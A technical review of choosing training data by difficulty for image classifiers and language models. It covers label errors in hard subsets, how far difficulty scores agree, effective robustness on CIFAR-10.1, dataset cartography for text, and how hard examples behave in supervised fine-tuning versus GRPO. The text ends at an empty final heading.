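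Wrong labels are the most serious problem with training only on the hardest examples. Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, and the changed examples had the most forgetting events. Even a low error rate matters, because selecting hard examples concentrates the errors. Seedat and colleagues estimate that under 0.5% of labels are wrong in CIFAR-10 and over 5% in ImageNet. If all the errors fell in the hardest tenth of each dataset, they would make up under 5% of that tenth in CIFAR-10 but over half of it in ImageNet.

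### Separating useful examples from errors

The most direct way to check for label errors is to relabel a random sample of the selected examples without looking at the original labels. A sample of 100 is enough to estimate the share of errors to within about 10 percentage points. Swayamdipta and colleagues used a similar check to test an automatic filter. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples from the model's confidence alone. They then ran the classifier on the original data and relabelled 50 examples it flagged and 50 it did not. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 76% and 4%. The filter is useful for finding likely errors,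 but deleting everything it flags would also remove many good examples.

*DynClean* (2025) sets the cut-off in a similar way. It assigns some training examples to a class that does not exist, trains the model, and treats other examples as mislabelled if they score as badly as the reassigned ones.

Comparing predictions with labels over the course of training also helps to distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictions for hard but correctly labelled images agreed with the label some of the time, while predictions for mislabelled images mostly disagreed with it throughout training. In the table above, D is therefore more likely than C to be mislabelled. The check works best before the network starts to memorise labels. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) found that early updates push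 even mislabelled images towards their true class, and that the network fits the wrong labels only later.

Dropping the hardest few per cent is cruder but needs no relabelling. When Paul and colleagues trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out the 500 or so images with the highest EL2N scores, about 1% of the dataset. When some images had random labels, the best subset left out more. The benefit depends on how many labels are wrong. Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, by removing the images with the lowest C-scores, up to the point where they began to lose rare but valid ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer errors, this worked no better than removing images at random. The cut-off is best chosen on a validation set, ideally one with carefully checked labels.

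A single ranking can also leave some classes almost empty, because average difficulty varies between classes. Selecting the same number of hard examples from each class prevents this. The same approach works for known groups within a class, but it cannot protect groups that nobody has labelled. Paul and colleagues suspect that very small subsets of high-scoring examples lose entire subpopulations. The loss in accuracy can be large. When Cho and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.7% with random images but only 38.7% with the images that had the highest EL2N scores.

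### Difficulty depends on the model and the moment

The order of images from easy to hard is largely the same for all ordinary image classifiers. Andreassen and colleagues measured this with the dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models classifies correctly and the more accurate one gets wrong. This share was low for pairs of testbed models.

Models with high effective robustness (ER) depart from this scale. Zero-shot CLIP correctly classified about 8% of the images that every testbed model got wrong, and a Big Transfer network correctly classified about 10%. The Big Transfer network's dominance probability was unusually high at its peak ER, but was similar to that of the testbed models after the network converged. Its scale of difficulty therefore seems to have moved back towards the common one as its ER fell.

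A C-score may not reflect how hard an example is for the pre-trained model being fine-tuned. Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between C-scores from several convolutional networks, but they left networks fine-tuned after self-supervised pre-training to future work. The 5,000 CIFAR-10 images ranked hardest in the 2021 experiment were hard for the networks that produced the scores, but some may have been easy for a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Scoring examples by the pre-trained model's own loss avoids this mismatch.

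Difficulty also changes during training. Cho and colleagues plotted the confidence and variability of ImageNet examples at different epochs and found that easy examples become uncertain and then settle earlier than harder ones do. A variability score taken at epoch 60 of 90 therefore favoured fairly easy examples. Selecting examples only once, at the start, means relying on a ranking that gradually becomes outdated.

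### How far the scores agree

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared difficulty scores on CIFAR-10, averaging most of them over 40 training runs. The rank correlations between scores were all above 0.6, and a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation. This suggests that a score that takes little compute can often replace one that takes much more.

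More recent comparisons are less reassuring. Cho and colleagues (2025) found that scores taken at a single point in training, such as EL2N, vary considerably between runs, while scores that track the whole of training are steadier. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) left one image segmentation dataset out of a comparison because AUM, EL2N and forgetting gave inconsistent results on it. Evidence also conflicts on whether EL2N correlates with memorisation, measured as the drop in accuracy on an example when it is removed from training. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78, but Paul and colleagues had found no correlation on CIFAR-100.

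Language models seem to learn examples in a fairly stable order. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a consistent order across ten runs with models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Human judgements of difficulty are a poor substitute. Kordi and colleagues found little or no positive correlation between most human measures, such as school grade, and their IRT difficulty ratings. The number of reasoning steps correlated with IRT difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, a harder set.

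Even when scores correlate highly on average, the selection can be very noisy. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs, then did the same with five other runs, and 5–20% of the examples moved between the easier and harder halves of the dataset. Scores also varied more for hard examples than for easy ones. A developer who selects a small hard subset should therefore average several runs where possible, and repeat the selection with different seeds to see how many of the same examples are selected again.

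## Fine-tuning a classifier on hard examples only

The original evidence that hard examples raise effective robustness (ER) comes from one small experiment on CIFAR-10. Some of the possible explanations for the gain would make it much less useful. Experiments with text classifiers are larger and more encouraging, but their best results came from ambiguous examples rather than the hardest ones.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

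Andreassen and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by C-score, which measures how often networks classify an image correctly when it was left out of their training. They made three training sets of 5,000 images each, one with the easiest images, one with the hardest and one chosen at random. Each set had 500 images per class, so a single difficult class could not dominate the hard set. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on each set for 100 epochs, once starting from ImageNet weights and once from random weights.

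Peak ER on CIFAR-10.1 during training was highest with the hardest images and lowest with the easiest. Final in-distribution (ID) accuracy was highest with the random images, lower with the easiest and lowest with the hardest. The paper plots ER against ID accuracy but has no table of values, and its text describes only the order. The text also does not give the ER remaining after 100 epochs.

Training on hard images also raised effective robustness in the randomly initialised network. This is surprising, because networks trained from random weights otherwise stay close to the testbed line, even when they train on small random subsets. At least part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on pre-training.

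The experiment is limited to one run per condition, one small architecture and one subset size. The only shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, is small enough that each ER value is uncertain by about 2 points. It is also a replication of the original test set, so the result is weak evidence about larger shifts, such as a move from photographs to drawings.

### Why hard examples might raise effective robustness

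The 2021 version of the paper suggests two explanations. Andreassen and colleagues left both out of the journal version.

One possible explanation from Andreassen and colleagues is that CIFAR-10.1 contains more hard images than CIFAR-10, so training on hard images brings the training data closer to the shifted test set. They cite *Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) as suggesting that harder images cause some of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.1. That paper introduced CIFAR-10.2, another replication of the test set.

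The table shows how much this could matter if hard images made up 20% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 40% of CIFAR-10.1, and the two sets were otherwise alike. The accuracies on easy and hard images are invented, and the predictions come from the published CIFAR-10 line.

| Training images | Accuracy on easy images | Accuracy on hard images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ER |
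|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 30% | 82% | 69% | 68.7% | 0.3 |
| Easiest | 95% | 15% | 79% | 63% | 65.2% | −2.2 |
| Hardest | 80% | 50% | 74% | 68% | 59.8% | 8.2 |

The network trained on the hardest images has 8.2 points of effective robustness (ER), although it scores lower on both test sets than the network trained on random images. Its accuracy is only 30 points lower on hard images than on easy ones, compared with 65 points for the other network, so it loses less accuracy when hard images become more common. The three invented networks rank in the same order as the real ones on both ER and in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

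Some direct evidence suggests that CIFAR-10.1 is harder than CIFAR-10 rather than different in kind. Recht and colleagues added half of it, 1,010 images, to the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained a network. Accuracy on the other half was 85.1% and 85.4% in two attempts, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. If the new images had been very different in kind, training on some of them should have helped more. But the added images made up only 2% of the training data, and with about 1,000 test images, a gain of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Recht and colleagues also looked at the images that most models got wrong and found that people could recognise all of them, so "hard" here means hard for networks.

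The second explanation is that hard images are more diverse than easy ones. Easy images of a class may mostly look alike, while hard ones include odd angles and unusual backgrounds. Andreassen and colleagues suggested this because models pre-trained on more diverse datasets had higher ER, but this is weak evidence because those datasets were also larger.

Part of the gain may also be a measurement effect, like the ER that a model gains by sometimes guessing at random. Results above the line can appear without any selection of hard examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes two networks trained on slightly altered CIFAR-10 images whose labels look wrong to people. The networks scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, but both beat the linear prediction from their CIFAR-10 accuracy. That prediction came from a line fitted to raw accuracies, which fits worse at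 low accuracy than a line fitted to logit-transformed accuracies, so some of the excess may come from the fit.

However, low accuracy alone cannot explain the CIFAR-10 experiment. The networks trained on the easiest images were also less accurate than those trained on random images, but they had less ER. ER seems to depend on which images a network gets wrong. In this respect, the measurement effect and the harder test set are largely the same explanation, because both predict higher ER for any network that loses accuracy on easy images but keeps it on hard ones.

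### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most informative control would compare the networks on original test images that are as hard as the shifted ones. In the invented example, the random and hardest networks would score 69% and 68% on an original test set with 40% hard images. These are the same as their scores on the shifted set, so there would be no robustness to the shift left to explain.

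Matching the difficulty takes some care. If the networks that score the test images have trained only on CIFAR-10, they will rate an unfamiliar image as hard, and the matching will remove part of the shift itself. CIFAR-10.2 makes this easier to avoid because it has 10,000 training images as well as 2,000 test images. A developer could:

1. Train a few dozen networks on equal numbers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 training images.
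2. Score every test image in both sets by the share of these networks that classify it correctly.
3. Draw a subset of the CIFAR-10 test set with the same spread of scores as the CIFAR-10.2 test set.
4. Compare the networks fine-tuned on hard and random images on this subset and on CIFAR-10.2.

If the two networks differ by about the same amount on both sets, better accuracy on hard images explains the gain. If the network trained on hard images does relatively better on CIFAR-10.2, it has probably learned something that helps with the shift itself.

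Repeating the original experiment on CIFAR-10.2 would be much less informative. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift in both replications to changes in how human annotators filtered the images. *Deephys* (2023), which compares the responses of individual neurons across datasets, found that neurons responded to almost identical features in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. It links the 10% drop in performance to the many mislabelled and difficult images in the newer set.

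A different kind of shift would be a better second test. CINIC-10 and STL-10 have similar classes to CIFAR-10, but their images come from ImageNet instead of the Tiny Images collection. A network pre-trained on ImageNet may therefore have already been trained on the test images. The random-weights version of the experiment avoids this problem, as would pre-training on another dataset.

To test the effect of diversity, the developer could select 5,000 images of average difficulty whose features in the pre-trained network differ as much as possible. If these images raise ER about as much as the hardest ones do, difficulty is not needed for the gain. To test for the measurement effect, the developer needs only the usual comparisons with the mixing line and with ordinary fine-tuning at the same ID accuracy.

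### Ambiguous and hard examples in text classification

In "Dataset Cartography," Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on selected thirds of four text datasets, including the most ambiguous third (highest variability) and the hardest-to-learn third (lowest confidence).

They paired each dataset with an OOD test:

- WinoGrande, with the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar commonsense questions.
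- SNLI and MultiNLI, which both ask whether one sentence follows from another, with NLI Diagnostics, a set of examples written by hand to test particular language skills.
- QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, with Adversarial SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences.

Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy, in per cent.

| Fine-tuning data | WinoGrande / WSC | SNLI / Diagnostics | MultiNLI / Diagnostics | QNLI / Adversarial SQuAD |
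|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Ambiguous third | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

Training on the ambiguous third of the data beat training on the full dataset on every out-of-distribution test, by 1.6 to 2.2 points. In-distribution accuracy fell by a point on WinoGrande and stayed within 0.2 points of full training on the other three datasets. Training on the hard-to-learn third also beat full training out of distribution, but by only 0.2 and 0.3 points on the two Diagnostics comparisons, and its in-distribution accuracy was lower on all four datasets.

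These results are much better than the CIFAR-10 ones. OOD accuracy went up while ID accuracy hardly changed, so a testbed line isn't needed to interpret them. However, some of the differences are small for the size of the test. WSC has 424 questions, so the 1.6-point gain there is about seven questions. The SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs, so all of them are probably a little too high. The QNLI result is the most convincing because its OOD test has more than 5,000 examples and its figures are averages over three runs.

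On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues also tried a subset chosen for diversity, favouring examples far apart in the model's feature space. The model trained on it scored 86.5% on WSC, between those trained on the random third and the ambiguous third. This hints that diversity could contribute to the gain, but it is weak evidence because WSC has so few questions.

Training on the most ambiguous examples in WinoGrande worked well when the subset was at least 25% of the data. At 17% or less, the model performed at chance, even after restarts with different seeds, although random subsets still trained successfully until they reached 1% of the data. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples fixed this and raised ID accuracy above that of a random subset, but OOD accuracy was the same or lower. Easy examples seem to be necessary for training to get started, at least for this model.

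Hard-to-learn examples can fail much more badly than the table suggests. In a small replication, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a much smaller model, on parts of SNLI. They call their test data out-of-distribution, but it is SNLI's own test set, so these are ID accuracies:

| Fine-tuning data | SNLI test accuracy |
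|---|---|
| All | 89.8% |
| Random third | 87.9% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 82.9% |
| Ambiguous third | 88.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 58.6% |
| Half hard-to-learn, half ambiguous (a third in total) | 40.2% |

Training on the ambiguous third again came close in accuracy to training on the full dataset. Training on the hard-to-learn third scored 33 points lower than it did with RoBERTa-large. Bishnu and Gondoputro found several wrong labels among the hard examples and suspect that these partly caused the drop. Model size may also matter, and so may tuning, because Swayamdipta and colleagues searched for a new learning rate for every subset. A developer who sees a collapse like this could try other learning rates before concluding that the data caused it.

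### Hard examples when the labels are clean

If wrong labels make the hardest examples less useful for training, those examples should be more useful in data without errors. *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (İnce, Zeraati and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial test. Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen "squeezed" only in passive sentences, such as "The book was squeezed", has to interpret "The girl squeezed the strawberry".

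Two of their datasets are synthetic and free of annotation errors. CFQ turns questions into database queries, and COGS turns sentences into logical formulas. Because the output is a sequence, İnce and colleagues had to adapt the difficulty score. Their best version averages the probabilities of the correct output tokens with a geometric mean, so a single very unlikely token makes the whole example look hard. They trained small transformers from random weights, with these accuracies on the generalisation tests:

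| Training data | CFQ | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 42.5% |
| Random third | 34.0% | 18.7% |
| Easy-to-learn third | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Ambiguous third | 17.7% | 3.3% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 36.6% | 53.5% |

On CFQ and COGS, training on the hardest examples was clearly better than training on the ambiguous ones. This also held with two other difficulty scores, although the ambiguous third of COGS then reached 20% and 27%. The gain over full training on COGS is less certain than it looks, because the standard deviation between runs was about 7 points for both the hardest examples and the full data. Training on the hardest half of the data beat full training on both datasets, with 42.5% against 37.7% on CFQ and 47.5% against 36.8% on COGS.

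The hard examples were longer than average, but an analysis of the errors does not suggest that this prepared the models for longer test sentences. On CFQ, the improvement was mainly on sentences of average length or shorter. On COGS, the models got better at using known words in new roles but still scored zero on sentences with clauses nested more deeply than in training.

Clean labels are probably only part of the reason. İnce and colleagues also tested a dataset of natural requests, such as scheduling a meeting, where annotation errors are possible. Training on the hardest half still beat full training, scoring 15.9–17.5% against 15.6% on one version and 4.5–6.8% against 4.2% on the other. These differences are tiny for about 660 test examples, but a random half scored much lower, at 5.9% and 0.4%. The study doesn't report ID accuracy, which may have fallen.

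### What differs between the experiments

The CIFAR-10 experiment used images with low C-scores, which networks usually get wrong. These images are closer to the hard-to-learn subsets than to the ambiguous ones, which networks get right for part of their training. The better text result therefore doesn't replicate the image result, and training on an ambiguous subset of CIFAR-10 might well reduce accuracy less than training on the hardest images did.

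The experiments also differ greatly in subset size. The hardest 5,000 images are 10% of CIFAR-10, while the text experiments mostly used a third of each dataset, or between about 13,000 and 181,000 examples. The lowest-confidence third probably includes many ambiguous examples, which would explain why selecting for low confidence and selecting for ambiguity gave similar results with RoBERTa-large. A smaller subset of the hardest examples is more extreme, and any label errors make up a larger share of it. Repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with the hardest third, about 16,700 images, would show how much of the lost accuracy came from the subset's small size.

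The kind of shift matters too, because examples that are hard in training may not resemble the ones that are hard after the shift. *Understanding Out-of-distribution* (Adila and Kang, 2021) is a preliminary study of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Models for this task often learn to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. The examples that stayed hard in training were those where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, but the hard examples in an OOD test set built from fiction were those where it gives the right answer. Extra training on the hard training examples could therefore make a model worse on that test. On CIFAR-10.1, training on hard images may help because the new images are hard in the same way.

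ResNet-18 and RoBERTa-large are old, small models by 2026 standards. Anyone repeating these experiments on a current vision model should calculate the difficulty scores with that model. A useful comparison would train on the hardest and the most ambiguous examples at several subset sizes, from a tenth to half of the data, and compare them with random subsets of the same sizes, using several seeds.

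## Choosing data by difficulty for language and vision-language models

Hard examples have different effects in the two main ways of fine-tuning language models. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. A hard example has a high loss, so it usually changes the weights more than an easy one. In the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the model samples several answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores. If it never answers a question correctly, there are no differences to learn from, so advice about hard examples in SFT doesn't apply to GRPO.

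### Difficulty and the amount of data in supervised fine-tuning

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* splits three datasets of worked solutions into equal thirds by reasoning length, counting longer solutions as harder, and fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, on each third. It tests the maths runs on Math500, a set of 500 problems, and the science run on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

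| Training data | Test | Shortest third | Middle third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math, 94,000 examples | Math500 | 61.1% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenMath, 200,000 examples | Math500 | 71.7% | 70.1% | 69.0% |
| OpenScience, 200,000 examples | MMLU | 53.4% | 53.0% | 41.2% |

No third was best on all three datasets. To find out why, the researchers varied both difficulty and the number of training examples. They sorted OpenMath into seven bands by solution length, from under 1,000 tokens (word pieces) to 16,000–20,000, and trained on 1,000 to 128,000 examples from each band. With the number of examples fixed, accuracy rose with difficulty up to a peak and then fell. The peak moved towards harder examples as the training set grew. Similarly, removing the longest tenth of OpenR1-Math helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

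Solution length is a debatable measure of difficulty, because a longer solution also contains more text to learn from. However, the pattern held with two other measures. When the researchers scored questions by the base model's loss, the best band moved from 0.6–0.8 with little data to 1.2–1.4 with more. When they used the failure rate of a much larger model, it moved from 0–25% to 25–50%, so even with more data, the best questions were ones that the larger model usually solved.

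Runs with more data also trained for longer. Each OpenMath run made one pass through its data in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. The paper reports that the training loss had converged in all experiments, which lessens this concern. Training on a small hard set for as many updates as a large one would be a more direct check.

The study gives no formula for the best difficulty. The best level also depends on the model, since the stronger base model benefited from a wider range of difficulty. A developer would have to compare a few difficulty bands at the dataset size they plan to use.

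### Why the best difficulty might shift

To look for a mechanism, the same researchers used iGSM, which generates school maths problems whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. They first trained a model on problems with 2 to 8 operations, then fine-tuned it on a single difficulty level and tested it on problems with 2 to 20 operations. Fine-tuning on easy problems improved accuracy on easy problems but reduced it on hard ones. Fine-tuning on a small number of very hard problems reduced accuracy at every level. With more data, fine-tuning on hard problems began to improve accuracy on hard test problems.

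They explain this with a bound on the average test loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × TV

Here n is the number of training examples and C is the largest possible loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far fine-tuning moves the distribution of the model's weights from the pre-trained one. TV, the total variation distance, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the training and test data differ. The square-root term bounds the generalisation gap, which is the extra loss on new examples of the same kind as the training data. The TV term bounds the extrapolation gap, which comes from the difference between training and test data.

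Harder training examples may require larger changes to the model, which increases KL. If the test contains hard problems, they may also reduce TV. Suppose that C = 1, δ = 0.05, an easy dataset has KL = 50 and TV = 0.4, and a hard one has KL = 500 and TV = 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the balance changes:

| Training examples | Easy data: generalisation + extrapolation | Hard data: generalisation + extrapolation |
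|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.51 + 0.20 = 0.71 |
| 128,000 | 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |

More data shrinks the penalty for the larger change but doesn't change the mismatch, so the hard dataset has the smaller bound once n is large. The argument is suggestive but not a proof. The paper acknowledges that the bound doesn't require harder data to increase KL, and a smaller bound on one model's loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

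The argument also depends on the test data being harder. If they differ in some other way, such as style or language, hard training examples may not reduce the mismatch. The larger change to the model would then have drawbacks and no benefit.

### Hard images in vision-language fine-tuning

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, found that training on hard examples greatly reduced the out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the objects in 10,000 ImageNet images from 100 classes. After initial training on 400 examples, they sampled eight answers per image. They called an image easy if all eight were correct, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they ran SFT on equal numbers of images from each group.

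| Training images | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial round only | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

The models trained on medium images and those trained on hard images have almost the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so comparing them requires no testbed line. Those trained on hard images scored 15 points lower on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, and almost 8 points lower on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

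This is the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result, where training on the hardest images gave the highest effective robustness (ER) and the lowest ID accuracy. The kind of shift may explain part of the difference, because CIFAR-10.1 seems to contain harder images of much the same kind as CIFAR-10. But ImageNet-A also consists of hard images, and training on hard images still reduced accuracy there. The examples that are hard for one model in training are evidently not always a good match for those that were hard for another.

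In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues found that even a small share of hard images was harmful. They compared training on all the images, 13.5% of which were hard, with training on only the others, using the same number of steps in every run.

| Method | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all images | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% |
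| SFT, medium only | 92.2% | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| GRPO, all images | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% |

Leaving out the hard images lowered ID accuracy by 2.3 points and raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 6.3 and 5.4 points. That is worthwhile if at least 30% of the images the model is used on resemble either shifted set. When hard images made up just 5% of the training data, accuracy was 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.5 points lower on ImageNet-A than with no hard images.

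Lu and colleagues suggest that hard examples do this damage because they produce larger gradients, which lets a few of them dominate training. They measured larger gradients from hard data throughout training, but didn't test whether reducing those gradients restores OOD accuracy. Capping the size of each example's gradient would be a simple test.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. If the 5% error rate that Seedat and colleagues estimate for ImageNet holds for these 100 classes, and every mislabelled image falls in the hard group, then more than a third of that group is mislabelled.

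The effect was much smaller on a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes. Leaving out hard examples changed the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by less than 1.3 points on every test. More data did not reliably remove the problem. With 100,000 images from 200 classes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.8 points higher on ImageNet-R when trained only on medium images than when trained on everything, down from 6.2 points with less data. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the advantage grew from 5.9 points to 10.8.

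### Training on one difficulty level

Kordi and colleagues tested a much more drastic restriction than leaving out hard examples, which was to train on a single level of difficulty. They divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins, using the difficulty ratings they had fitted with Item Response Theory. They then ran SFT on one bin at a time, with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and tested each model on the other nine bins.

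Neither easy nor hard training data helped consistently across all difficulty levels. Models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on, and the gains shrank as the gap widened. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made a 14-billion-parameter model worse at the easy questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, no bin made much difference.

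Most of these bins are small. A tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is about 130, so each accuracy score has a standard error of around 4 points. The individual results are therefore noisy, but the overall pattern is more convincing because it appears across models and datasets. Hard data would also be expected to do worst with training sets this small. Kordi and colleagues didn't train on mixtures of bins, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better a mixture would have been.

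Training on a narrow range of difficulty may hurt partly because it also narrows the range of content. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on the hardest 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets. They tried five difficulty scores, including perplexity, confidence and variability, but random selection often worked as well as selecting by difficulty, or better.

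To measure coverage, they clustered the examples by the model's internal representations and compared the mix of clusters in each subset with the mix in the full dataset. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two mixes differed more, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations seem to pool subsets of different sizes. Small subsets tend to have both worse coverage and lower accuracy, so size probably accounts for some of the relationship.

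Their selection experiment is better evidence. Taking one example from each of many clusters worked about as well as random selection on the three datasets and better than a method that balances difficulty with diversity. On Tülu 3, a much more varied collection of training data, it beat every other method when the subset was small. These results are all for ordinary accuracy, so whether coverage also protects OOD accuracy remains open.

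Hard examples can still be the better choice for a narrow skill. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) describes a translation system that has to use the correct specialist terms. With the same amount of data, term accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, and general translation quality did not fall. Replacing a quarter of the easy examples with hard ones gave 71% of the gain. The largest improvement, 15.7 points, was in translation into Russian, although the terminology data contained no Russian.

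This is one of the few cases where hard examples helped under a shift other than greater difficulty. The hard examples had passed the same quality checks as the easy ones, so they probably contained fewer errors than a hard subset of an unfiltered dataset would. An unfiltered random sample also came within 1.3 points of the filtered one, because the source already contained many hard sentences.

### Why GRPO learns nothing from some questions

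GRPO needs no worked solutions, only a way to score answers. For each question, training proceeds as follows:

1. The model samples a group of G answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

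If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, so the rewards produce no update. The only remaining influence on the model is the penalty that many versions of GRPO apply to keep it close to its starting point.

When the answers are mixed, the size of the advantage depends only on how many are correct. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give it as √(wrong/correct) for a correct answer and −√(correct/wrong) for a wrong one. For a group of eight:

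| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers provides no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the question. With eight answers, this chance is under 1% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 10% or 90%, and 92% when p is 1% or 99%. Sampling more answers helps when successes are rare, but not when p is exactly zero. At p = 5%, the chance of no signal falls from 66% with eight answers to 19% with 32.

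The formula treats hard and easy questions alike, but their usefulness changes in opposite directions as the model improves. A question the model solves 10% of the time becomes more useful as its solve rate moves towards 50%, while one it solves 90% of the time moves towards 100% and stops contributing.

SFT has no such filter, because every example comes with an answer to imitate. Lu and colleagues argue that this difference is why GRPO often generalises better. In their experiments, SFT on medium images alone gave the 7-billion-parameter model an average OOD accuracy of 60.4%, compared with 59.5% for GRPO on all images. That fits their explanation, but SFT on easy and medium images reached 62.1%. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from leaving out hard images rather than from concentrating on medium ones.

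### GRPO on the hardest tenth of a dataset

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* tested four ways of choosing 10% of a training set for GRPO. The researchers sampled five answers to each GSM8K question from the base model and ranked the questions by success rate. They trained the model for 1,000 steps on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth, or on a random tenth. The table gives the rise in accuracy on the GSM8K test set, in percentage points.

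| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Here hard examples raised ID accuracy more than random ones did, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiment. The difference was almost 5 points for the two Qwen models and about 1 point for the other two. The 1-point difference is within the sampling error of a test with 1,319 questions. The advantage of hard questions over easy ones was much larger.

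The results fit the mixed-rewards explanation fairly well. For Qwen3-4B, 34% of training steps on the hardest questions had mixed rewards, compared with 19% for random questions and under 4% for the easiest. Across all models and subsets, this percentage explained about two thirds of the variation in improvement. Mixed rewards don't explain everything, since the middle tenth had more mixed groups than the random tenth but led to a smaller gain.

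The size of the gains calls for some caution. To improve by 39.4 points, Qwen3-14B must have started at 60.6% or lower, which seems low for a model of its size on school maths. Some of its answers may have been correct but in a form the scoring program could not read. If so, some of the "hardest" questions were hard only because of formatting, and training on them would fix the formatting especially quickly.

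### Questions that are too hard

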